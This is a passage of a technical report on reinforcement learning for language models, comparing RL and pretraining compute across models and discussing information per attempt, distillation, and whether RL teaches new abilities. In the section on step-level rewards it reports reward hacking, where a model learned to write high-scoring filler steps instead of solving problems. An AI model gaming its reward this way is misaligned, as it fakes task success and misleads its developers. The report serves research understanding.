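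Other evidence from 2025 suggests that RL did not yet normally match pretraining in compute. A month before Grok 4, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* described labs' RL spending as generally small, especially next to pretraining. In August, OpenAI released GPT-5, which took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes this partly to OpenAI prioritizing post-training, which brought better marginal returns, and partly to its inability to scale post-training quickly to GPT-4.5's total training compute. That puts a rough ceiling on GPT-5's post-training compute but doesn't show how it compared with the compute used in GPT-5's own, smaller pretraining run.

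*DeepSeek-V3.2*, published late in 2025, puts the post-training budget at more than 10% of the pretraining cost. If DeepSeek meant V3's original pretraining and measured in GPU-hours, the budget was at least 266,000 hours, or 1.8 times the total for R1.

Only part of this was RL on the final model. DeepSeek first used RL to train separate specialist models in six fields, including mathematics, programming and web search. It then used the specialists to write training data for the final model, and ran a combined RL stage on that model. The specialists' RL should count toward what the final model needed, but writing example answers and training the model to imitate them is not RL. Before post-training, DeepSeek also trained the base model on another 946 billion tokens, 6% of the original 14.8 trillion, to adapt it to a new attention mechanism. It is unclear whether to count this as pretraining,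 but doing so would slightly lower the compute percentage.

DeepSeek named insufficient post-training compute as one of three reasons why open models had fallen behind closed ones. This suggests that the leading American developers were already spending more on post-training, but it is an informed guess, because DeepSeek couldn't see its competitors' accounts.

### Cursor's coding models

The first clear claim that post-training had used more compute than pretraining came from Cursor, which had not built its own base model from scratch. In February 2026, *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) announced that Cursor had scaled RL 20 times further than for Composer 1, on the same pretrained model, and that post-training compute now exceeded the compute used to pretrain that model.

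If nearly all of this post-training was RL, Composer 1's RL must already have used around 5% as much compute as pretraining, or more. That is close to DeepSeek's figure for R1, so the sequence is plausible. But Cursor didn't name the base model in its announcement, so outsiders can't check the pretraining compute it was comparing with.

A small base model would not by itself explain the result. The number of parameters affects both stages equally, so the comparison depends on the numbers of tokens. At 8 operations per RL token and 6 per pretraining token, RL uses as much compute as pretraining when the model has trained on three quarters as many RL tokens. For a model pretrained on 10 trillion tokens, that is 7.5 trillion, over a hundred times what R1-Zero generated. If Cursor was counting GPU-hours rather than operations, and RL ran at a third of pretraining's utilization, 2.5 trillion would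 be enough. Either number is very large by the standards of early 2025. Parity would be easier to reach if the base model had been pretrained on relatively little text.

Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026, building it on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Cursor reports that 85% of the model's total compute went into "additional training and RL". Moonshot had used the other 15% to train Kimi K2.5, so Cursor used 5.7 times as much compute as Moonshot.

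Cursor's 85% of the compute includes continued pretraining as well as RL, according to *Introducing Composer 2.5*, and Cursor doesn't publish the split. Out of every 100 units of compute, Moonshot used 15 and Cursor used 85. RL very likely used more than Moonshot's 15. It may also have used more than 50, or 59% of Cursor's compute, which would exceed Moonshot's work and Cursor's continued pretraining combined. This is plausible because Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2 and created harder ones as the model improved, but the number of tasks doesn't determine the compute.

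This share also depends on whether compute is measured in GPU-hours or FLOP. If the 85% refers to GPU-hours, and if all of it was RL running at a third of pretraining's utilization, then Cursor's share of the FLOP would be 65%. Post-training would still be well ahead of pretraining.

Both models are weak evidence about general-purpose models. Programming is unusually well suited to RL because tests can check the work automatically. In one kind of synthetic task, Cursor has an agent delete a feature from a working program, then asks the model to rebuild it and bases the reward on the program's own tests. Few other professions offer millions of exercises that can be checked this way. Cursor also started from a base model that another developer had pretrained, so almost all of Cursor's own compute went into later stages. A developer that pretrains its own model has to decide whether additional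 compute would help more during pretraining or afterward.

Cursor's next model may provide a better comparison. In May, Cursor announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using 10 times as much total compute. It did not say in the announcement how that compute would be split between pretraining and RL.

### The price of an RL run in October 2026

The most detailed recent accounts come from Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that RL cost $2.6 million for the larger model, Pro, and $0.9 million for the smaller, Flash. About two thirds of the tasks were programming, and the rest included general tool use, design and cybersecurity.

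Xiaomi doesn't give a price for pretraining, but its other figures allow an estimate. Pro has 42 billion active parameters and trained on 30 trillion tokens, which works out to 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Flash has 15 billion active parameters and trained on 48 trillion tokens, which works out to 4.3 × 10^24. If Xiaomi pretrained as efficiently as DeepSeek did with V3 and paid $2 per GPU-hour, pretraining cost about $12 million for Pro and $7 million for Flash. The cost of RL is then about 21% of the cost of pretraining for Pro and 13% for Flash. These percentages could easily be off by a factor of two, because Xiaomi's chips, prices and efficiency may differ from DeepSeek's.

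The figures also cover only the main RL run. Before that run, Xiaomi trained both models on a data mixture with many examples of agents at work. Afterwards, it had each model learn from several specialist teacher models, some of which had also been trained with RL. Including the teachers' RL would raise the RL figure by an unknown amount.

The same run used very few tokens compared with pretraining. Each training step used 1,568 tasks with 16 rollouts each, and each rollout was 110,000 to 150,000 tokens long. Xiaomi's published timeline covers 30 steps. If those were the whole run, Pro made about 750,000 rollouts, far fewer than R1-Zero, and trained on 81 to 111 billion tokens, about 0.3% of the number used in pretraining. At the usual estimate of 8 operations per parameter per token for RL and 6 for pretraining, RL used 0.4% to 0.5% as many FLOP as pretraining. This leaves out attention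 over very long rollouts, the attempts that Xiaomi discarded and the models that graded the rest.

On these assumptions, Xiaomi paid $23 to $32 per million tokens of RL and about 40 cents per million tokens of pretraining. The extra arithmetic explains only a small part of this 60- to 80-fold difference. Idle chips, long contexts and failed runs probably explain much of the rest, and the run may have had more steps than the timeline shows.

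Generation took 43.8% of Pro's RL cost, updating the model took 43.5%, and grading took 12.7%. In the 2025 systems described earlier, rollouts took up to 91% of the time. Xiaomi's system generates and trains at the same time, and pauses long attempts instead of waiting for them, which may be why generation and updating now have nearly equal shares. Grading is expensive because Xiaomi has AI agents compare the solutions in a group, including those that pass the same tests.

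Xiaomi's results suggest that a strong model doesn't need as much compute for RL as for pretraining. After the final stage with the specialist teachers, Pro scored 71.9 on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, compared with 74.0 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 73.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was far behind on some other tests, particularly those of exploiting security flaws.

### What the leading developers disclose

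OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't appear to have published a ratio of RL to pretraining compute for any of their 2026 models. DeepSeek doesn't seem to have updated its figure for V3.2, and Moonshot doesn't seem to have published one for its recent models.

Anthropic came closest to disclosing its RL compute when it filed to go public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. At most 27% went to serving customers, and at least 66% to training, research and internal use. Anthropic treats its chips as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it divides them, so the filing doesn't reveal how much went to RL.

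*Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces estimates by SemiAnalysis, an outside analysis firm, of how OpenAI and Anthropic combined divide their compute. In these estimates, pretraining falls from 67% of the total in early 2024 to 7% at the end of 2026, while post-training and RL rise from 5% to 55%. Pretraining therefore goes from 13 times as much compute as post-training and RL to about one-eighth as much.

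These estimates cover whole companies, including experiments and unreleased models. Denain and Wu found that the final training runs of released models used only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The figures for two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12% and 23% respectively. A company might do hundreds of small RL runs for each one used in a product, or build several products on one pretrained model. Either would make post-training a larger share of the company's compute than of the compute used to train any single model.

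These companies probably use more compute for pretraining than they did before, even though its share of their compute fell from 67% to 7%. This is true if their total compute grew more than 9.6-fold over the period, and Anthropic's compute bill nearly quadrupled just between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

The growth in RL compute is easier to believe than its exact size. Much of it comes from work that older runs hardly needed. Lambert mentions using AI to grade tasks that can't be checked automatically, and monitoring models' reasoning. OpenAI put the compute for this monitoring at about 20% of the inference compute being monitored. The tasks have also become much longer. In one day of RL at Microsoft, the median attempt at a mathematics or science problem took 7 minutes, while the median software engineering attempt took 93 minutes and 249 turns. A developer can therefore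 multiply its RL compute without adding any tasks or attempts.

### Orders of magnitude, 2022 to 2026

The table gives each later stage as a percentage of pretraining. Where the developer didn't publish the percentage, it comes from the calculations above.

| Model | Date | What was counted | Compared with pretraining | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | March 2022 | RL stage, including mixed-in pretraining text; FLOP | 1.6% | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* |
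| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | January 2025 | RL; GPU-hours | 3.8% | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | RL; unit not stated | About 100%, if the unlabelled chart is to scale | Lambert |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Late 2025 | All post-training; cost | Over 10% | *DeepSeek-V3.2* |
| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | All post-training; unit not stated | Over 100% | Cursor |
| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | Continued pretraining and RL; unit not stated | About 570% | Cursor |
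| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | October 2026 | Main RL run; money | About 13% | *MiMo-V2.6* |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | October 2026 | Main RL run; money | About 21% | *MiMo-V2.6* |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, all models | End of 2026 | All post-training, including experiments; estimated | About 790% | Lambert |

In 2022, pretraining used about 100 times as much compute as reinforcement learning (RL). InstructGPT's published figures give a ratio of about 60, or about 400 if the pretraining text used in the RL stage is excluded. In early 2025, the ratio was about 25 in GPU-hours and between about 125 and 315 in FLOP.

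At the end of 2026, the gap between pretraining and RL compute varies by developer. Measured in money or GPU-hours, pretraining is still ahead by a factor of about five to eight at Xiaomi, while post-training is ahead by a factor of about six at Cursor. For the leading general-purpose models, pretraining and RL are probably within a factor of ten of each other, and RL may well be the larger. This estimate broadly fits Epoch AI's 2025 forecast that reasoning training would catch up, but no leading developer has confirmed it. The gap may be wider in FLOP, judging by Xiaomi's token counts.

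Scaling up RL now adds much more to total training compute than it once did. R1-Zero's RL used 3.8% as much compute as its pretraining, so a tenfold increase in RL would have raised the combined total by only a third. For MiMo-V2.6-Pro, at an estimated 21%, the same increase would multiply the total by 2.6, and where the two stages use equal compute, by 5.5. A forecast that treats RL as a small addition to pretraining therefore fits the models of early 2025 much better than those of late 2026.

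## How much does a model learn from each attempt?

A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit per attempt, so RL provides thousands to millions of times less information per unit of compute than pretraining. Models still improve quickly under RL, probably because the reward concerns exactly what the developer wants and a good base model often needs only a small change. This shortage of information matters more when a model has a lot to learn or almost never succeeds.

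### Ord's calculation

The best-known version of this argument comes from Toby Ord, who estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that the shift from pretraining to RL cuts the information a model can learn from an hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and identifying one of them with no other information takes about 16 bits. Accounting for how common each token is reduces this to about 11 bits, and also using the preceding text reduces it further. Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of new information for most of pretraining.

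If a model succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail reward carries on average at most this many bits:

H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

A rare outcome carries a lot of information but adds little to the average because it seldom happens. At a success rate of 1%, a success carries 6.6 bits and a failure only 0.014 bits, so the average is about 0.08 bits per attempt. Dividing that by the number of tokens in the rollout gives the information per token.

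| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Bits per token, 10,000-token rollout | Bits per token, 1,000,000-token rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 × 10^-4 | 1 × 10^-6 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 8.1 × 10^-6 | 8.1 × 10^-8 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 1.1 × 10^-6 | 1.1 × 10^-8 |

Even at a 50% success rate, RL with the shorter rollouts provides 30,000 times less information per token than pretraining, and RL with the longer ones provides 3 million times less. Ord's range uses rounder, lower numbers, and its low end would fit rollouts of only a few hundred tokens.

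Ord took 10,000 tokens per attempt as typical of early reasoning models, and guessed that 1 million would be typical for tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. Xiaomi's rollouts in 2026 fall between the two, at 110,000 to 150,000 tokens each. At best, these rollouts provided 330,000 to 450,000 times less information per token than pretraining. Because RL also needs more arithmetic and uses GPUs less fully, the gap per GPU-hour could be about four times larger.

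The figure of 3 bits per token is the least certain part of the calculation. Ord checks it against GPT-4, assuming about 10^12 parameters and 10^13 training tokens. Those parameters take up about 3 × 10^13 bits of storage, or 3 bits per training token. But a network can't use all its storage for what it learns. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that offers a fine-tuning service, cites earlier research that found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 could have retained only 0.2 bits per training token. The gap for a 10,000-token rollout would then still be a factor of 2,000, down from 30,000, provided the model retained everything in the reward.

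The one-bit limit has a firmer basis. Thinking Machines Lab gives a short proof for policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO. The update from one rollout is the product of two things:

update = (direction that makes the rollout more likely) × advantage

The model can calculate the direction without knowing the reward. All the information in the update about which behaviour earns a reward therefore comes from the advantage, a single number. If the advantage can take only B different values, the update carries at most log2 B bits about the reward, however many parameters the model has. Other kinds of RL can exceed this limit. For example, an algorithm that also learns to predict what its environment will do next gets information from every observation.

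### Why the base model matters

The success rate affects the amount of information as much as the length of the rollout does. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made this point by comparing RL with supervised learning on an answer one token long. If the model gives the right answer with probability p, being shown that answer in supervised learning provides −log2 p bits. At a success rate of 0.1%, that is about 10 bits, almost 900 times the 0.011 bits from an RL attempt. At 50%, both provide one bit.

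RL therefore works poorly when it starts from a weak model. Patel argues from scaling laws that each tenfold improvement in the success rate takes roughly the same amount of compute. A model that starts at one success in 100,000 would then spend most of its training at success rates where it learns almost nothing from the reward. At a success rate of 0.1%, GRPO would waste 98% of its groups of sixteen attempts because they contain no success.

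By the same calculation, if better pretraining raises a model's success rate from 0.1% to 10%, each attempt provides 41 times as much information, with no change to the RL method. Part of RL's apparent efficiency therefore comes from pretraining, and a forecast that counts only the RL stage leaves out much of what made it work. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), agrees with Patel on this and sees it as the reason for mid-training, in which developers train a model on text resembling the target tasks before RL begins. Mid-training raises the success rate and leaves less for RL to change.

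The formula is symmetrical, so a model that succeeds 99% of the time learns as little per attempt as one that fails 99% of the time. Ord notes that this could be a problem for developers who need very reliable models, because the last few failures take many attempts to train away. Developers can get more information per attempt by choosing harder tasks, but that information is only about the harder tasks.

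### Bits of different value

R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts, so its rewards carried at most 5.3 million bits. By Ord's estimate of 3 bits per token, DeepSeek-V3's pretraining text carried about 44 trillion bits, 8 million times as many. Yet training on those rewards raised the model's accuracy on competition mathematics about fivefold, which would be very hard to explain if all bits were equally useful.

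Millidge at first accepted Ord's reasoning but later found that it conflicted with the results, since RL can produce strong gains within ten training steps. Millidge's explanation is that most of what a model learns from pretraining text is irrelevant to the task at hand, even if it is useful for other tasks. To predict a web page well, a model has to learn about its author's spelling, the names in the story and many other details that don't help it fix a program. The reward in RL, by contrast, depends directly on whether the program works.

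*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) explains how RL separates what is useful in a model's attempts from the rest. The attempts differ in countless ways, most of which have nothing to do with success. These irrelevant differences appear in good and bad attempts alike, so their effects cancel out over many samples, while the effects of features that lead to success add up. A model that imitates example answers has no rewards to compare, so its training has to give the wording of an answer as much weight as its logic.

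A target at every token can be harmful. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, also from 2025, describes training Qwen3-32B to imitate its own unfiltered answers. On average, these answers contained nothing new for the model to learn, but its ability to follow instructions got worse at every practical learning rate. This was probably because each batch differed slightly from the model's average behaviour and training reinforced those chance differences.

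Millidge overstates the case by treating the reward as pure signal. A model can fail because of one incorrect tool call, and a badly designed checker can reward cheating. Millidge also argues that imitating a model's own successful attempts works less well than RL because the useful signal gets lost among the other tokens. That isn't always true, because in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, imitation worked as well as the full RL run once RL had found good attempts to imitate.

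Ord anticipated part of this criticism. The calculation gives a ceiling on what a model could learn, and Ord acknowledges that the model may not reach it in either stage. Ord also grants that the exact wording of a hasty internet comment is worth very little. Ord's best guess is that the lack of information limits how widely RL improves a model. RL can make a model very good at the tasks it trains on, but pretraining also improves it at thousands of things nobody had in mind.

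The evidence on breadth is consistent with this guess but doesn't confirm it. Tan and colleagues found that RL on mathematics barely improved programming, but training on mathematical text alone might not have improved it much either. Millidge similarly argues that pretraining seems to generalize further only because ordinary text contains so many different tasks. If that is right, a developer could make RL improve a wider range of skills by using more varied tasks, and the number of bits would matter less than their content.

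### How small an update can be

If RL provides little information, a small change to the model should be enough to store it. Researchers have tested this by limiting how many parameters RL can change. The usual method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weight matrices and adds a correction to each one. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, and their width, called the rank, determines the number of new parameters to train.

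Thinking Machines Lab applied RL to the base model Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of mathematics problems. The harder set had about 10,000 problems, with 32 attempts at each, so its rewards carried at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 LoRA has about 3 million parameters in this model, which should be more than enough to store that information, and it reached the same peak accuracy as training all 8 billion parameters. Larger experiments with Qwen3-8B-Base gave almost identical learning curves for every LoRA rank and for full training, and similar results on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. In supervised fine-tuning on large datasets, by contrast, low-rank versions fell behind once they ran out of capacity. *Tina* also combined LoRA with RL, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and reported a gain of over 20% in reasoning performance with a tiny fraction of the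 usual compute.

Morris and colleagues went much further with TinyLoRA, which adjusts existing directions in the weight matrices and shares the same few numbers across many layers. They used it to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

| Parameters trained | Accuracy after RL | Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
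| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The 13 parameters take up 26 bytes. Some of the improvement may have come from learning how to present an answer, because the untrained model's score depends heavily on the test set-up. In the researchers' other experiments, which use baseline scores from an earlier study, the same model starts at 88.2% on GSM8K, and training 13 parameters raises its score only to 91.8%.

Those other experiments used harder training problems and are more convincing. The model's average score on six mathematics tests was 40.3 before training, 50.1 after training 13 parameters, 53.2 after training 196, and 55.2 after training all 7.6 billion. Training 13 parameters gave about two thirds of the full improvement, and training 196 gave 87%. A version of Qwen specialized in mathematics needed larger updates. Its full improvement was larger, from 37.2 to 59.5, and training 196 parameters gave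 only 29% of it.

Llama models generally needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen for the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues say this may be because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining. They also suggest that the model already has the necessary knowledge and mainly has to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. All their tests are in mathematics, so the results don't show that 26 bytes could teach a model to run a laboratory or manage a large software project.

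The 13-parameter run also shows that a small update can take a lot of compute to find. The model went through 7,500 problems three times, with four attempts per problem, which makes 90,000 attempts. At a limit of one bit per attempt, the rewards carried up to 90,000 bits, but the trained parameters hold only 208, less than 1/400 of that limit. Storing the update takes almost no memory, but the developer still has to run all 90,000 attempts. Small updates are evidence that RL has little to change in a good base model, but much weaker evidence about how much compute it takes to find the right change.

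### Partial credit and step-level rewards

A developer can try to reduce that search by helping the model learn more from each attempt, most simply by giving partial credit. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions by searching, and compared three kinds of reward. After equally long training, the average share of exactly correct answers had risen from 9.2% to between 27.1% and 30.7%. The reward that counted only exact matches did worst in all three repetitions, even though the test measured exact matches. In theory, a finely graded reward can carry many bits, but Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones.

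Process reward models score each step of a solution. They can still provide a signal when every attempt at a problem fails and a model trained with GRPO would learn nothing. In that case, the method in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks the attempts by the quality of their steps.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained three Qwen models with a reward for each reasoning step. Their method matched the results of pass-or-fail rewards in 30% of the training steps. That figure doesn't include the training of the process reward model that gave these rewards, which used a large set of human judgments about individual reasoning steps.

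The result also depended on how Cheng, Qiao and colleagues combined the scores for each step. The standard approach adds up the rewards of all later steps, so a model can raise its total by writing more steps that score well. When they used it, their model learned to write introductory thoughts, which the reward model scored highly, without solving the problem, and training collapsed almost immediately. They instead valued each solution by its worst step, which removes the incentive to add more good ones. Some cheating remained even then, and their best model also used pass-or-fail rewards on a tenth of the problems.

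DeepSeek tried process reward models while building R1 and listed them among its unsuccessful attempts, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model may learn to produce steps that merely sound correct. Newer results are more encouraging, but the gains are moderate. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) derived a score for every token from an existing process reward model. Average accuracy on six tests was 7.2% higher than with GRPO, and 4.7% higher than with an earlier method that trains its reward model during RL.

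Agents that take many actions can also get step-level feedback without a separate reward model. One method finds situations that occur in several attempts at the same task, then compares what happened after each action taken there. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that these comparisons become unreliable when only a few attempts pass through the same situation, so the extra feedback may not help much.

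### Learning from error messages

A failed program often produces an error message showing what went wrong and where. Ordinary RLVR reduces this message to a reward of zero. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) found a way to use the message without a second model.

The model first writes an attempt as usual. It then receives the error message, or a successful attempt at the same problem, and goes through its original attempt again without writing a new one. At each position, the method compares the probability of the next token with and without the feedback:

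advantage of a token = log(probability with feedback ÷ probability without feedback)

Suppose the model gave a faulty piece of code a probability of 60%, and gives it 10% after reading the error message. The advantage is then log(1/6), or −1.8, so training makes that code less likely. Tokens that the feedback doesn't affect get an advantage near zero. The second reading takes little time because the model can process the whole attempt in parallel.

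The method scored 48.8% with Qwen3-8B on LiveCodeBench v6, a test of competitive programming, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO. It matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. On science and tool-use tasks that provide no error messages, Hübotter and colleagues used successful attempts as feedback for failed ones. The method's average accuracy was 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, but GRPO did better on some tasks, including biology.

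The method can also help before the model has solved a problem even once, which GRPO can't do. On very hard programming questions, it found solutions with a third as many attempts as repeated sampling needed. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), the model instead uses feedback to write a corrected second attempt, and training makes its first attempts more like the corrected ones.

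Cursor used a related method in Composer 2.5, where a rollout can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist and then recovers, that one mistake among hundreds of tool calls hardly affects the final reward. Cursor inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and trains the model to act as it would have with the hint. This training targets only that turn. Cursor hasn't published how much compute this saved, but the method's use in a commercial model shows that it works outside small experiments.

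### Learning from a teacher

The largest measured savings come from on-policy distillation. The student model writes its own attempts, as in RL, but a stronger teacher model scores each token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it. The student therefore gets feedback on its own mistakes at every token and can learn from an attempt without finishing it.

Thinking Machines Lab cites results from the Qwen team on AIME 2024. From a starting score of 55.0%, RL reached 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800. In a more direct comparison, the company trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL, then used the resulting model to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than 10 training steps, whereas RL had needed 70. Because distillation also worked with shorter attempts and smaller batches, it used 50 to 100 times less compute.

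| Method | Measured saving compared with RL | Not included in the saving |
|---|---|---|
| Step-level rewards (*Stop Summation*) | Same results in 30% of the training steps | Human judgments and training the reward model |
| Feedback from error messages (Hübotter and colleagues) | Same accuracy with a quarter of the attempts | Making environments that explain failures |
| On-policy distillation (Qwen team) | 10 times fewer GPU-hours, with a higher score | Training the teacher |
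| On-policy distillation (Thinking Machines Lab) | 50 to 100 times less compute | The RL run that produced the teacher |

A teacher that assesses every token of a 10,000-token attempt provides thousands of times as much feedback as a single reward, but using one cut the number of training steps only about 7- to 10-fold. Counting bits of feedback is therefore a poor way to estimate how much compute a better method will save.

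Thinking Machines Lab describes RL as mostly a search for strategies that work. In distillation, a student model can skip this search only because its teacher has already done it. Distillation is useful to a developer who wants a small, cheap version of a strong model, or who wants to combine several specialist models into one, as Xiaomi did. A developer training the strongest model in the world has no better teacher to copy, so it must still do the search itself.

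## Does reinforcement learning teach new abilities or bring out existing ones?

RL can need few distinct tasks and change a model only slightly, but whether future abilities will need as little training depends on whether the model gained a new ability or became more reliable at one it already had. A base model that solves a kind of problem once in fifty attempts already has most of what it needs, and RL only has to make the successful approach more common. If the base model never solves such problems, a pass-or-fail reward gives it nothing to learn from, so the small amount of training needed in the first case is a poor guide to how much the second would need.

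In short academic runs on standard tests, RL mostly brings out abilities that the base model already had. But in some controlled experiments, models learned to solve problems they had failed on all 128 attempts, often by combining or improving steps they could already carry out. For tasks with many steps, it is hard to tell whether RL taught a new ability or brought out an existing one.

### How accuracy can rise while coverage falls

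Researchers usually look for existing abilities by giving the base model many attempts. Their measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The score on a whole test is the average over its problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@256 is the share of problems the model solves at least once in 256 tries.

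Suppose a test has six moderately hard problems and four very hard ones, and RL makes the model much better at the moderately hard problems but slightly worse at the very hard ones.

| | Success rate, six problems | Success rate, four problems | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 20% | 2% | 12.8% | 69.4% | 99.8% |
| After RL | 90% | 0.1% | 54.0% | 60.6% | 69.0% |

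RL has quadrupled accuracy, but the base model solves more problems when both models get 16 or more attempts at each. This can happen because RL maximizes the average reward, so a method that works on most problems can displace one that only a few problems need. The trained model hasn't necessarily lost the ability to solve the four hard problems, since it would have a 90% chance of solving each one with about 2,300 attempts.

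### Base models with hundreds of attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models (Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) with RL-trained versions of the same models on six mathematics tests, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The RL-trained models were ahead on the first attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Programming and visual reasoning tests gave similar results.

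Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps brought most of the improvement on the test problems and lowered pass@256 by only 0.8 points, or about seven problems. After that, the model improved mainly on the problems it was training on, and pass@256 fell faster. With 128 problems per step, it had gone through the training set about 29 times by step 450. Some of the later decline in pass@256 may therefore be due to overfitting. Tan and colleagues found clear overfitting at 100 repetitions but not at 25.

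Yue and colleagues also compared six RL algorithms. The trained models' pass@256 on the test problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for the base model. The evidence that RL failed to increase the number of solvable problems is therefore stronger than the evidence that RL reduced it.

Yue and colleagues checked whether the base models' success came from lucky guesses, since hundreds of attempts at a problem with a short numerical answer give many chances to be right by accident. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest of GSM8K's school-level problems. Of the 25 such problems the base model solved, 24 had at least one correct answer backed by valid reasoning, compared with 23 of 25 for the RL-trained model. Guessing is also very unlikely to produce a program that passes its tests. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved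 23 and the RL-trained model solved 20, including only one that the starting model had missed.

They also found that the base model assigned about the same probability to the RL-trained model's answers as to its own most typical ones. That suggests the base model could already produce those solutions, but the comparison covered only two problems.

Even by this measure, RL left much of the base model's potential unused. The trained models' first-attempt accuracy was still more than 40 percentage points below the base model's pass@256, the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts. A developer could therefore get large gains from RL without teaching the model anything new.

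### Rewards that carry no information

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a stranger result that supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
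| The most common of 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of 50% | 21.4 |
| An answer in the required format | 13.8 |

In the same comparison, training on a single problem with a correct answer added 26.0 points, only slightly more than rewarding wrong answers did. The one-problem experiments described earlier are therefore partly evidence about Qwen's pretraining.

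Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to the model's tendency to write solutions as Python code without running it. Before training, the model did this in about 65% of its answers, and those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After training with any of the uninformative rewards, the share of answers containing code rose to about 90% or more. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, a share of 90% would have raised the score by 8 points, to 57.6%. Training with random rewards raised it by 21 points, so the model must also have improved in other ways.

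Researchers disagree about how random rewards can have a consistent effect. In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can change a probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% reaches the upper bound at 1.2%, but a token with a probability of 90% never reaches its bound, which would be 108%. Training can therefore strengthen habits the model already has, even when the rewards are random. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues instead that clipping mainly changes how varied the model's output is. On its account, strong models improve because most of their answers are already right, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes.

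A third explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems in its training data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, cites an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was shown the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and correctly reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them. Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. On the 2025 edition of AIME, which appeared after these models' training data ended, Shao and colleagues found that correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed Qwen's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Llama and OLMo models gained little from uninformative rewards on any of the tests, and some got worse.

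How much RL seems to improve reasoning also depends on how researchers test the base model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that anyone claiming an improvement should at least show that the RL-trained model beats the base model given a good prompt or a few worked examples. Prompting may bring out some of the same abilities without further training.

### Equal scores, unequal potential

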